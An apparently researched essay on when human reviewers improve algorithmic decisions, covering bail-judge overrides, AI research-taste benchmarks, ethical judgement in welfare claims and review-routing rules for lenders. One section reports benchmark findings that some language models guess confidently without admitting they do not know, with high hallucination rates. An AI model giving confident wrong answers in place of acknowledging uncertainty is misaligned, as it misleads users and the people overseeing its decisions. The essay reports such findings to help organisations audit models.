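Reviewers differ, and some do know something about a case that the model does not. In the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, for example, 10% of bail judges made overrides that beat the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the researchers tried to find out what set these judges apart. The court assigned cases to judges at random, so easier cases were unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers then collected details from the case reports, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances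 and the pretrial officer's recommendation.

Adding these details made a machine-learning model more accurate at predicting the better judges' decisions and less accurate at predicting the worse judges' decisions. This suggests that the better judges responded to the additional facts consistently. They were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address did not predict misconduct particularly well. An out-of-state address is a tempting false broken leg because it seems plausible that someone from another state will not come back for trial.

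The study had only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people. The result is reasonable evidence that skill exists, but in any group of 62 a few will look good by luck. Before it relies on particular reviewers, a lender should therefore pick out its best on one set of cases and check on a later set that they are still ahead.

Finding good reviewers may also make them less necessary, because a developer could probably add some of what they know to the algorithm. The researchers got the aggravating circumstances, for example, from written reports. The reviewers' remaining advantage would then come only from knowledge that nobody can write down.

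On this evidence, a lender should assume that overrides do more harm than good until its own results show otherwise. But it should not ban them altogether, because a ban would also stop the officer who has seen the severance letter from overriding the model.

### When the model can read the whole file

A traditional scoring system can't use a severance letter. A language model can read it and would probably work out why it matters, just as it would work out that someone with a broken leg is unlikely to go to the cinema. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention that language models could in theory use material such as clinical reports to predict behaviour. Once a lender gives the whole file to such a model, the facts in it are no longer available only to the officer. The officer still has information that isn't in any document, such as something the applicant said on the phone, unless an AI system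 also makes the calls.

Knowing which facts matter is a separate ability from having them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability with proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart, and asked 19 models which proposal in each pair was better.

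The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so most of the models were not clearly better than chance.

The researchers and the models read the same proposals, so the researchers' advantage presumably came from experience, such as knowing which techniques tend to work or what others have already tried. The bank clerk who knows what three missed payments in one month mean has a similar advantage.

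Two features of the test limit what the gap shows. First, the test treats a researcher's preference as the right answer, so even a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Second, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the selection of confident answers. Some had misread a proposal, and others had different expectations about what would work. The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and experts may have much less to add on the rest.

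Extra context helped some models and not others. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 rose from 46% to 60% when it was also given the scoring guide the researchers had used. When the guide also included examples of the researchers' past judgements, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 48% to 54%, but Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. With only 92 pairs, some of these changes may be due to chance. But the models' written explanations suggest that examples can mislead, because models often used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked instead of what makes a proposal good.

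Showing the models the question that each proposal answered seems to have made them less accurate. Under the scoring guide, how well a proposal answered the question was not supposed to count, but the models often counted it anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals that answered the same question rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. So models can also give too much weight to something that doesn't matter, as the judges did with out-of-state addresses.

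*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found little benefit from extra context in a different kind of test. Six models, acting as research agents, read recent papers on language technology, proposed 415 small experiments and forecast whether each would reach a threshold set in advance. The agents could also read the papers' code and search the literature. Their forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments.

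Other results are much better for AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human experts at choosing experiments on tasks with a fixed goal. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses of this kind of skill that put AI above an expert baseline. In Hall and Myers's own test, the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Models seem to do best where someone has already decided what counts as success. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap in their test too, partly because Fable 5 already reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

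All of these tests are about research, so their results may not apply to loan applications. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes closer to ordinary office work. Hong gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. Missing context could explain this, but so could plain mistakes.

A reviewer's advantage over the model is temporary, so a lender should measure it again whenever the lender changes the model or gives it more documents. If the model gets the whole file but reviewers still see only a summary screen, the reviewers may end up with less information about the applicant than the model has.

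### Writing down the reason

Before a lender assigns reviewers, it can check what information they can get that the model lacks. It lists the model's inputs and the date of its latest training data, then lists everything a reviewer can consult, such as documents, other computer systems, local news and the applicant. If the second list contains nothing new, the lender should either give reviewers something more, such as time to phone applicants, or reconsider whether it needs them to improve accuracy.

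The lender can then ask for a reason with every override. Four short questions are enough to show the difference between the two overrides from the German bank interviews:

| Question | Couple with the severance payment | Customer whose loan a colleague rejected |
|---|---|---|
| What is the new fact? | A payout covers the ten months until the pension starts | Another borrower in the same industry once defaulted |
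| Where does it come from? | The severance agreement | A colleague's memory |
| Did the model already have it? | No, it treated the man as having no income | Possibly, if it uses past defaults by industry |
| Why does it change the answer? | The couple can keep up the payments | Unclear, since one default says little about another firm |

The colleague may still have been right, but the answers in the right-hand column should make a manager want to know more. Reviewers should write their answers before anyone knows how the loan turned out, because hindsight makes almost any reason look good. "Experience" or "a bad feeling" should not count as a fact. Reasons of mercy or fairness should go in a separate field, because a reviewer who acts on them may still fully accept the model's prediction.

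The lender also needs information about cases that reviewers don't override. If it records payout letters only when they lead to an override, it can't tell how often such letters appear in cases the software got right, so it can't work out whether they meet the threshold of 11.5. It can solve this by asking reviewers to note the same kinds of facts in a random sample of all their cases.

Every few months, someone should group the overrides by reason and compare them with the results. If a reason is usually correct, the developers can try to add the fact to the model's inputs, or the lender can send all such cases to a person. If a reason is usually wrong, the lender can stop accepting it. This is likely to work sooner than scoring individual reviewers, because the lender can pool cases from several reviewers who give the same reason.

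People's stated reasons are not always their real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of bail judges who said they considered many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another experiment, a rule with two factors best explained the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. The lender should therefore also check which applicant characteristics predict each reviewer's overrides. If an officer always cites missing documents but mostly overrides refusals for applicants from one neighbourhood, the manager should ask why.

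## What ethical judgement people add

Imagine a welfare office that pays a benefit only if people claim within 30 days of losing their job. A woman loses her job on 1 March, goes into hospital on 10 March and comes home on 5 April. She claims on 19 April, which is 19 days late. The office's software has processed the hospital's letter, so the caseworker who reviews the claim has no extra information. The only open question is whether the office should pay her anyway.

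People who want a human to decide such cases often say that humans bring ethical judgement. They may mean that a person notices when a value is at stake, such as not penalising someone for being ill. They may mean that a person can weigh that value against others, such as fairness to everyone the office has turned away for missing the same deadline. Or they may mean that a person can answer for the result, to the woman and to anyone who asks about it later. A caseworker could notice the value but weigh it poorly and be in no position to answer for the result, so each claim needs its own test.

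### Noticing that a value is at stake

A program that only compares two dates will refuse the woman without flagging her case as unusual. Most caseworkers would at least hesitate, so people clearly add something to such software. It is harder to say what they add to a language model, which can list the considerations on both sides if the office asks.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The models' verdicts matched people's much less closely when people disagreed with each other. The models also drew on fewer values. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. A model might well mention the woman's illness but miss how humiliating it is to describe an operation to a stranger in order to get money.

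This doesn't show that a single caseworker would notice more than a model. The forum's answers came from many people, and a group nearly always mentions more values than any one member. The woman's claim is reviewed by one caseworker, who may have read forty others that day.

Models also do well when people judge moral reasoning without knowing its source. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations, some written by people and some by GPT-4. Participants rated GPT-4's as better on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. Fluent writing may explain part of this. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that sophisticated language may affect how intelligent people think a model is. The result is also little evidence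 of how well people or models notice moral questions, as a caseworker must when working through a pile of forms, because both were given questions already identified as moral.

#### When people would rather not know

People sometimes avoid noticing ethical problems. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment in which the economist Alex Chan tested this. Participants acted as loan officers and chose which of two unemployed borrowers would get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could look at this prediction, and many could also choose to see an explanation of it.

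About 80% of participants looked at the prediction, but only about 45% of those offered an explanation chose to see it. Some participants earned a bonus if the loan was repaid, which gave them the same interest as the lender. They were more eager than others to see the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if Chan had told them it might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people with neutral pay.

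Chan then replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, and the difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared. So these participants seem to have avoided information that could have made a profitable choice uncomfortable, and probably weren't just trying to read less. A caseworker with a target for closing claims has a similar reason not to open the hospital's letter.

#### Showing people the bias

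An office could instead point out the ethical problem to its reviewers. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 American adults without special expertise. Participants read profiles of people seeking parole and decided whether to grant it. The profiles came from real criminal records, which the researchers had altered so that race and sex had no connection with reoffending.

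Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order of the three conditions varied. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. The difference between a participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates averaged 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with the charts as well. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

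This is doubtful because the numbers of decisions differed. When someone makes only four decisions about each group, luck alone can produce a large gap, and the gap tends to shrink as decisions accumulate. A person who ignored race but matched these participants' 60% accuracy would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The published figures fall in much the same way. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant problem, but an experiment with equal numbers of decisions would be far more convincing.

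Participants' refusals of parole were more often correct with the charts, at 63% compared with 45% when people decided alone, but overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. When asked which group the AI was biased against, participants were right only 60% of the time, so an office that shows reviewers such a chart should also check that they can read it.

### Weighing values where the rules run out

Now suppose the office accepts late claims "for good reason" but has never defined a good reason. The woman had nine days to claim before she went into hospital and took two weeks after she came home. One caseworker may think that anyone would need two weeks to recover, while another thinks she could have filled in a short online form from bed. More facts might help a little, but someone still has to decide how much to expect of a sick person.

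An early program called MedEthEx shows why ethical judgement is hard to automate. A medical ethicist scored possible responses to medical dilemmas against four duties, such as respect for a patient's autonomy, and marked the response she thought was right. The program worked out a procedure that reproduced her judgements. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, and that medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and ethical theories. The developers therefore had to choose whose judgement to copy. Developers face a similar choice when people who label training data disagree.

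#### Judges, students and GPT-4o

The best evidence on how people and models weigh rules against other considerations comes from experiments with judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the precedent, an earlier decision by the same court, supported upholding or overturning the conviction. They also varied the defendant, who either regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the court. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question.

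The judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's, while the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times and compared its decisions with those of the judges and 91 law students. The contrast was greatest when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and students did so about 91% of the time, but only about 40% of judges did. With the same precedent but an unsympathetic defendant, every judge upheld the conviction.

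This could be mercy or favouritism. The sympathetic man was a Croat and the unsympathetic man a Serb, so the experiment can't separate the judges' response to remorse from any prejudice about nationality. Only about eight judges decided each version of the case. Oddly, they upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when the precedent was against it, which suggests that much of their behaviour was noise.

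Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and few people would want students as judges. This argument is weak because students, though less experienced, may still be better than judges at ignoring something the law tells both to ignore. The experiment shows that judges and GPT-4o weighed things differently, but it can't show who was right.

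GPT-4o could describe other ways of judging but did not adopt them. Posner and Saran gave it a legal puzzle about trapped cavers who eat one of their companions, in which five fictional judges each reason differently. When they asked how each judge would decide the war crimes case, GPT-4o predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would overturn it and one would not decide. But when they told GPT-4o to decide the case itself using each judge's philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction all five times. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it.

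Some of the other models Posner and Saran tested responded to sympathy when given the full case instead of a summary, but most still decided more like students than like judges.

#### An ordinary case

A war crimes appeal is very different from a benefit claim. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, used a car accident case instead. They asked 61 federal judges which of two states' laws applied to a badly injured passenger's claim. Under Nebraska law she would get $750,000 for pain and similar harm, while Kansas law limited this to $250,000. Some judges had to follow a strict rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to follow a looser standard and choose the law of whichever state was most closely connected with the dispute.

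In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran this experiment 200 times with GPT-5, which reached the legally expected answer every time. The judges did so in 52% of cases. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

The judges' departures from the law were partly systematic. They applied the $250,000 limit in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny an injured woman full compensation. They avoided the limit more often under the looser standard. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard had only one correct answer, so some judges may have been using discretion the law gave them. Others apparently made mistakes, such as confusing where the passenger lived.

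This is roughly what a welfare office gets when it leaves hard cases to individual caseworkers. Some of their departures from the rule will be humane and others will be errors, and a manager can't tell which from the outcome alone. GPT-4o and two Llama models from Meta also showed the inclination to avoid the limit, so it isn't uniquely human.

#### The sentence in the instructions

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three AI models with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance legal rules against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice.

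If the welfare office's model behaved like this, one sentence in its instructions would settle the woman's claim and every similar one. The person weighing the values would be whoever wrote that sentence, possibly a contractor who had never thought about hospital patients. The models in the study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025. Newer models might balance the two values better, especially with instructions that explain how, but an office should test this on its own hard cases first.

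Katz and Zamir also found that models' decisions varied much less than people's. This is a serious argument for models, because the woman's income shouldn't depend on which caseworker opens her file. But a model that is too harsh will be too harsh to everyone, with no soft-hearted caseworker to point out the problem.

A caseworker who reads the model's opinion before deciding may be swayed by it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people considered whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced their answers whether or not it came with an argument. If a caseworker sees the model's opinion first, their agreement with it is therefore poor evidence that the opinion is sound.

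### Answering for the decision

Many people would want a human to decide even if a model weighed everything perfectly. Posner made this point in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. When a case could go either way, he wants a person to toss the coin, because people can then argue about the result. Since nobody is better than anyone else at tossing a coin, he was not claiming that a human would be more accurate.

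Part of the argument is about legitimacy, or whether people have good reason to accept a decision even when they think it is wrong. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran doubt that voters would tolerate judgement by a machine that they can't influence as they can influence courts, for instance through the appointment of judges. This objection concerns who has the right to weigh values, so evidence that a model weighs them well doesn't answer it. But voters can't appoint individual caseworkers either. They influence a benefits system mainly through the politicians who make its rules, and those politicians could in principle approve a rule that software applies.

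If a hearing lets the woman explain herself to someone who can change the result, she may raise a point that nobody had noticed. She also gets to put her case to the person who must answer for the decision. Neither benefit requires that person to read every claim, as long as people get a hearing before the office refuses their claims.

Mercy mainly involves weighing a person's hardship against a rule. A caseworker who excuses the woman, although the rule has no exception, decides that her hardship matters more. A model can produce the same outcome, and she can pay her rent with the money either way. Some people would say that it is mercy only if someone understands her situation and chooses to spare her. They may be right, but that is a reason to value the act for its own sake, and an office should admit this instead of promising that mercy will make its decisions more accurate.

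In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, the philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it could predict exactly what a good human judge would decide. Afrouzi holds that a valid judgment has to rest on the right kind of reasons, whereas the AI's output would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

Human judges may not meet this standard either. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy for the defendant in their written reasons, although his character seemed to sway them. Three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite decision, while Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in GPT-4o's answers. On this evidence, an office can't assume that a caseworker's explanation is more honest than a model's.

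A caseworker can answer for the reasons behind a decision in ways that a model can't easily match. A claimant's lawyer can question the caseworker under oath. A manager can ask why an identical claim failed last week, and can discipline a caseworker who has no good answer. The caseworker can also apologise. These advantages don't depend on people being fair or consistent.

The argument that human reviewers are inconsistent, biased and easily swayed by incentives is therefore a strong reason not to rely on people to notice and weigh ethical concerns, but it has little bearing on whether a person should be accountable. The same is true of the finding that models reason well about dilemmas. But accountability requires only that someone with real power answers for the decision. That person could be the director who approved the deadline and the software, rather than a caseworker who checks each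 claim.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible person can also make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

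Suppose the welfare office gives a caseworker 80 of the software's refusals to review each day, which allows about five minutes for each. A supervisor must approve any override and has a target for keeping overrides low. The caseworker reviews the claim of the woman from the hospital and lets the refusal stand. When a newspaper reports her case, the office replies that a trained member of staff reviewed the claim, and it sends the caseworker on a training course.

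The office can now say that a human made the decision, but the woman is no better off, because the people who set the deadline, the workload and the target haven't had to explain anything. The next patient who claims late will probably get the same answer. A crumple zone undermines the strongest argument for a human decision, because the person who takes the blame can't fix the problem.

One way to spot a crumple zone is to ask whether the caseworker, with the time and authority they actually had, could have paid the woman without risking their job. If not, the office should hold responsible whoever could have changed those conditions. But a caseworker who had an hour, full authority and the hospital's letter, and still refused her without a reason, should answer for the refusal.

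### Who decides what

Much of the ethical judgement in the woman's case belongs in the policy. Somebody could decide that days in hospital don't count towards the 30-day limit. She spent 26 of the 49 days before her claim in hospital, which leaves 23, so her claim would be on time. The software could apply this rule to everyone, including patients who wouldn't think to ask for an exception. A single rule is also fairer than having each caseworker judge how sympathetic a patient seems.

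Ethical choices in AI systems need an owner senior enough to defend them in public. They are easy to overlook because many of them look technical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that when a system sorts people into high and low risk, someone has to choose the cut-off. Whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as high risk depends on how one weighs needless imprisonment against further crime, which data cannot settle. *No Walkovers*, an article from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, discusses using AI to assess how projects affect human rights. It similarly argues that AI tools should not determine whose concerns matter most, because that takes human expertise and accountability.

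#### Exceptions

No policy will cover every case. The next late claim may come from a man who was not in hospital himself but spent the month with his dying daughter. The office therefore needs a few named people who can make exceptions, and it should tell them which rules they may relax and how far. Their pay and targets should not depend on how many claims they refuse, given how Chan's participants behaved when they had a stake in the result.

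It makes sense to require more approval for severity than for mercy. One authorised caseworker could be enough to excuse a late claim. If a caseworker thinks a claim seems undeserving and wants to refuse it even though the claimant meets every written condition, a second person should have to agree. The law may forbid the refusal altogether, for instance if it is discriminatory.

#### Reasons

When a caseworker makes an exception, the reason they give should name the rule they set aside and the value they were protecting. "Sympathetic case" is too vague to guide anyone. "A patient should not lose income because she was too ill to fill in a form" is much better, because the office would then have to treat the next such patient the same way. If the caseworker would not want that, they probably had a different reason for the exception.

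The caseworker should write down their own view of a sample of hard cases before seeing the model's output. BIICL also recommends recording who reviewed the AI's findings, whether they agreed, and what evidence and final decision followed.

Written reasons won't reveal everything, as the experiment with judges showed. The office can run a similar experiment by giving its caseworkers invented claims that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the claimant's letter is polite or rude. If the polite claimants get more exceptions, politeness is influencing the caseworkers in a way they would probably never have written down and may not have known about. The office can run the same test on its software.

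#### Disagreement

When two caseworkers disagree about the woman, a manager should first find out why. If they disagree about whether she left hospital in March, the letter will settle it. If they read "good reason" differently, whoever owns the policy should say what it means. If they agree on the facts and the meaning of the rule but still disagree about the case, they are weighing her hardship against equal treatment differently. A third opinion would then only show which view is more common in that office.

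The office can test how much a claimant's result depends on the caseworker by giving the same 100 late claims to two caseworkers separately. Suppose each approves 60. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 52 of the 100 claims. If their actual agreement is also about 52, the result depends largely on which caseworker handles the claim. A higher figure would mean that they share at least some idea of what a good reason is.

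The office should record the claims its caseworkers disagree on and send them regularly to the policy owner, who can write rules for some of them. Until there is a rule, the office could pay a claim if at least one of two authorised caseworkers would, if it thinks that a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment. The policy owner should make that value judgement.

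## Choosing which cases go to a person

Few organisations can afford to have a person look closely at every case, and some would make worse decisions if they did. The invented lender from earlier loses $190,000 a month when people review all 10,000 of its applications, because the software gets only 800 (8%) wrong and review pays for itself only when the error rate is above about 14%.

The lender therefore needs a rule for picking applications. It can send reviewers the applications where the software is least confident, those where a mistake would be most serious, those where a second model predicts that a person would do better than the software, or a random sample. Reviewers will find different errors under each rule, so most organisations will want more than one.

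### A confidence threshold

Under a confidence threshold, the software estimates how likely each decision is to be right, for example 95%. The lender picks a cut-off, and decisions above it take effect automatically while those below it go to a person. If the break-even point is a 14% chance of error, the natural cut-off is 86%.

Some systems don't produce a usable confidence score. The technology publisher EM360Tech lists other signs of uncertainty that can trigger a review, including disagreement between models and cases unlike the training data.

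Suppose 1,000 of the lender's applications fall below the cut-off, and the software gets 400 of them (40%) wrong, which is half of its 800 errors. If reviewers still catch 60% of errors and change 5% of right decisions to wrong ones, the average review gains $120 from corrected errors, loses $15 from new errors and costs $20 to carry out.

| | Least certain 1,000 | Other 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors | 400 | 400 |
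| Error rate | 40% | 4.4% |
| Value of one review | +$85 | −$30.56 |
| Value of reviewing them all | +$85,000 | −$275,000 |

The lender turns a monthly loss of $190,000 into a gain of $85,000 by reviewing only the least certain applications, but it still makes 590 wrong decisions. Reviewers miss the software's error in 160 of these and introduce another 30 errors themselves. No reviewer sees the other 400 because the software's confidence is above the cut-off.

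An average gain of $85 per application doesn't show that the cut-off is in the right place. If the next 1,000 applications contain 100 errors, reviewing them loses the lender $12.50 per application, or $12,500 a month. A manager who extended review to all 2,000 would still see an average gain of about $36 and might well call the change a success.

### When the software is confident and wrong

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 decisions made with 90% confidence are right. The lender can check this by grouping past decisions by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

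Suppose the software's average confidence in the other 9,000 decisions is 99%. If that were accurate, they would contain 90 errors, but they contain 400. The lender can correct for this by reading "99%" as about 96%. But the correction doesn't change how the applications rank by confidence, so it doesn't help anyone find the 400 errors.

Even when scores are well calibrated, a threshold works only if they also separate likely errors from the rest. Software that is right 92% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every application a score of 92%, but those scores would be useless for choosing which cases go to a person.

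Some confident errors are unavoidable. Even if each of the 9,000 decisions really had a 95.6% chance of being right, about 400 would be wrong. The lender can reasonably accept those errors, since a 4.4% chance of error is far below the 14% at which review is worth its cost. It should worry about groups of applications where the software is wrong much more often than its scores imply.

These groups often exist because the software lacks a fact, which is why the couple with the severance payment could expect a clear red light and not a yellow one. A confidence threshold can therefore keep people from seeing the cases where they have information the model lacks, which seems to me its most serious weakness.

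#### Language models that guess

A language model can show low confidence by answering that it doesn't know, and an office can then pass the question to a person. This doesn't work if the model guesses instead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that measures both what models know and whether they recognise the gaps in their knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the test to report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to answer.

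Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Out of 1,000 questions that each model failed to answer correctly, Astra would have given a wrong answer to about 590 and each Google model to about 40.

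A more accurate model can still guess often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, the best result on the test. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. So it guessed on more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. An office should check both how often a model is right and how often it guesses, because a model like this gives few wrong answers but little warning of them.

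The rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In November the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the firm had removed some easy questions from the test in October, so the two Astra figures may not be comparable. The test covers recall of facts and can't show how often a model would be confidently wrong about a loan. To find that out, an office has to test the model on its own cases and repeat the test after every upgrade.

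Exempting cases from human review because they look easy is also risky. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed on all four related tasks in a group, their average fell to 85.8%, but they always got at least one task in each group right. This suggests an easy check, in which the office puts the same question to the model in several ways and sends the case to a person if the answers conflict. The check won't help with the severance payment, because a system that lacks the fact can give the same wrong answer every time.

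### A stakes rule

A stakes rule sends a case to a person whenever a mistake would cost more than a set amount, however confident the software is. For example, a lender estimates the loss from a wrong decision on each application and adds every application above the limit to the reviewers' queue. A reviewer then at least sees the large loans on which the software is confident but wrong.

That person may not improve the decision. For an average application, with an 8% chance of error, the lender's reviewers save 4.8 cents per dollar at stake by correcting errors and lose 4.6 cents by overturning correct decisions. The net gain is 0.2 cents per dollar, so a $20 review pays for itself only if a wrong decision would cost more than $10,000.

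For the 9,000 confident decisions, the same reviewers save about 2.7 cents per dollar and lose about 4.8 cents. Having them check these decisions therefore loses the lender money at any loan size, and the loss grows with the size of the loan.

A stakes rule therefore needs better review for the cases it picks. Suppose a slower review costs $60 and still catches 60% of errors, but overturns only 1% of right decisions. It would be worth its cost on high-confidence applications once a wrong decision cost more than about $3,500. EM360Tech recommends requiring a second person for high-value reversals and manual approvals. This should reduce the share of right decisions that are overturned, although it will probably also stop some good overrides.

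A dollar limit will also miss a $3,000 loan for a car that someone needs to get to work. That loan is small for the lender but may matter a great deal to the applicant. If the lender wants a person to consider such cases, it should name them in the rule.

### Learned deferral

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how well the person would do. Some applications are hard for officers too, and sending those to an officer costs $20 without improving the decision. In learned deferral, a second model estimates whether the software or the officer is more likely to be right about each application.

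Let m be the chance that the software is right about an application, and h the chance that the final decision would be right if it went to an officer. As before, L is the loss from a wrong decision and k the cost of a review. The application goes to the officer if

(h − m)·L > k

For this lender, k/L is $20/$500, so the officer must be more than four percentage points better than the software to justify a review. If reviews were free, any advantage would justify one. This rule is the earlier formula for the value of a review, with catch and spoil rates that can vary between applications.

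The invented examples below show where learned deferral and an 86% confidence threshold differ on whether a case should go to a person. They assume that the software's stated confidence matches its chance of being right.

| Application | Software right | Officer right | Confidence threshold | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income, full paperwork | 70% | 90% | Officer | Officer |
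| Very short credit history | 60% | 58% | Officer | Software |
| Near retirement, no current salary | 88% | 95% | Software | Officer |
| Steady salary | 97% | 96% | Software | Software |

The third row describes the couple's situation. The second model can't use a severance agreement that nobody has entered into the system, but it can learn from past cases that officers are often right to overturn refusals of people near retirement who have no salary.

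To build the second model, the lender collects past applications for which it has the software's decision, an officer's decision and the outcome. It then trains the model to predict from an application's details whether the software or the officer will be right. The officers must have decided some applications of every kind, because if they have seen only the uncertain ones, there is no evidence of how they would do on the rest.

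The selective labels problem also leaves gaps in the training data for learned deferral. The estimates describe particular officers using particular software, so they go out of date when the best officer leaves or the software changes. Learned deferral makes most sense for a large organisation that has a stable team and finds out quickly who was right. A small lender would probably do better with a confidence threshold and a short written list of situations that always go to a person.

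#### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose the second model selects 1,500 applications but the officers have time for only 1,000. The lender should rank the applications by expected gain and send the top 1,000, which raises the cutoff for review. If the last application on that list has an expected gain of ten percentage points, the cutoff that month is ten points. An application with an expected gain of six points then stays with the software, even though a review would have been worthwhile.

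If some applications take longer to review than others, the lender should rank them by gain per hour. An application worth $100 that takes an hour should wait behind three that are each worth $50 and take 20 minutes.

Asking the officers to hurry through all 1,500 would probably be worse. If their catch rate on the 1,000 least certain applications fell from 60% to 40%, the gain from each of those reviews would fall from $85 to $45.

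Workload also varies from day to day. If a lender fixes the number of reviews per day, an application might reach an officer on a quiet day but not on a busy one, which would be hard to justify to the applicant. A fixed cut-off treats all applications the same, but the queue grows on busy days. EM360Tech advises organisations to plan for times when no reviewer is free soon enough. Depending on the risk, they can temporarily allow or refuse the action, hold it, or fall back on fixed rules. A mortgage application can usually wait for an analyst, but a card payment can't wait long.

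### Random audits

The lender's reviewers never see its 400 confident errors, so they can't report them. The lender can estimate how many there are by having people review a random sample of the applications that no other rule has sent to a person.

If the lender checks 300 of the 9,000 applications, it should find about 13 errors, or 4.3%. Because that count is small, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2.5% to 7%, which means between 225 and 630 errors in the whole 9,000. If the lender checks 300 a month for a year and nothing else changes, it will have checked 3,600 applications, and the range will narrow to roughly 4% to 5%.

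The precision depends mainly on how many cases are in the sample, and hardly at all on their share of the total. The European Data Protection Supervisor's example of auditing 10% of decisions would give this lender 900 cases, which is plenty. An office that makes 200 decisions a month would get only 20, too few to learn much from.

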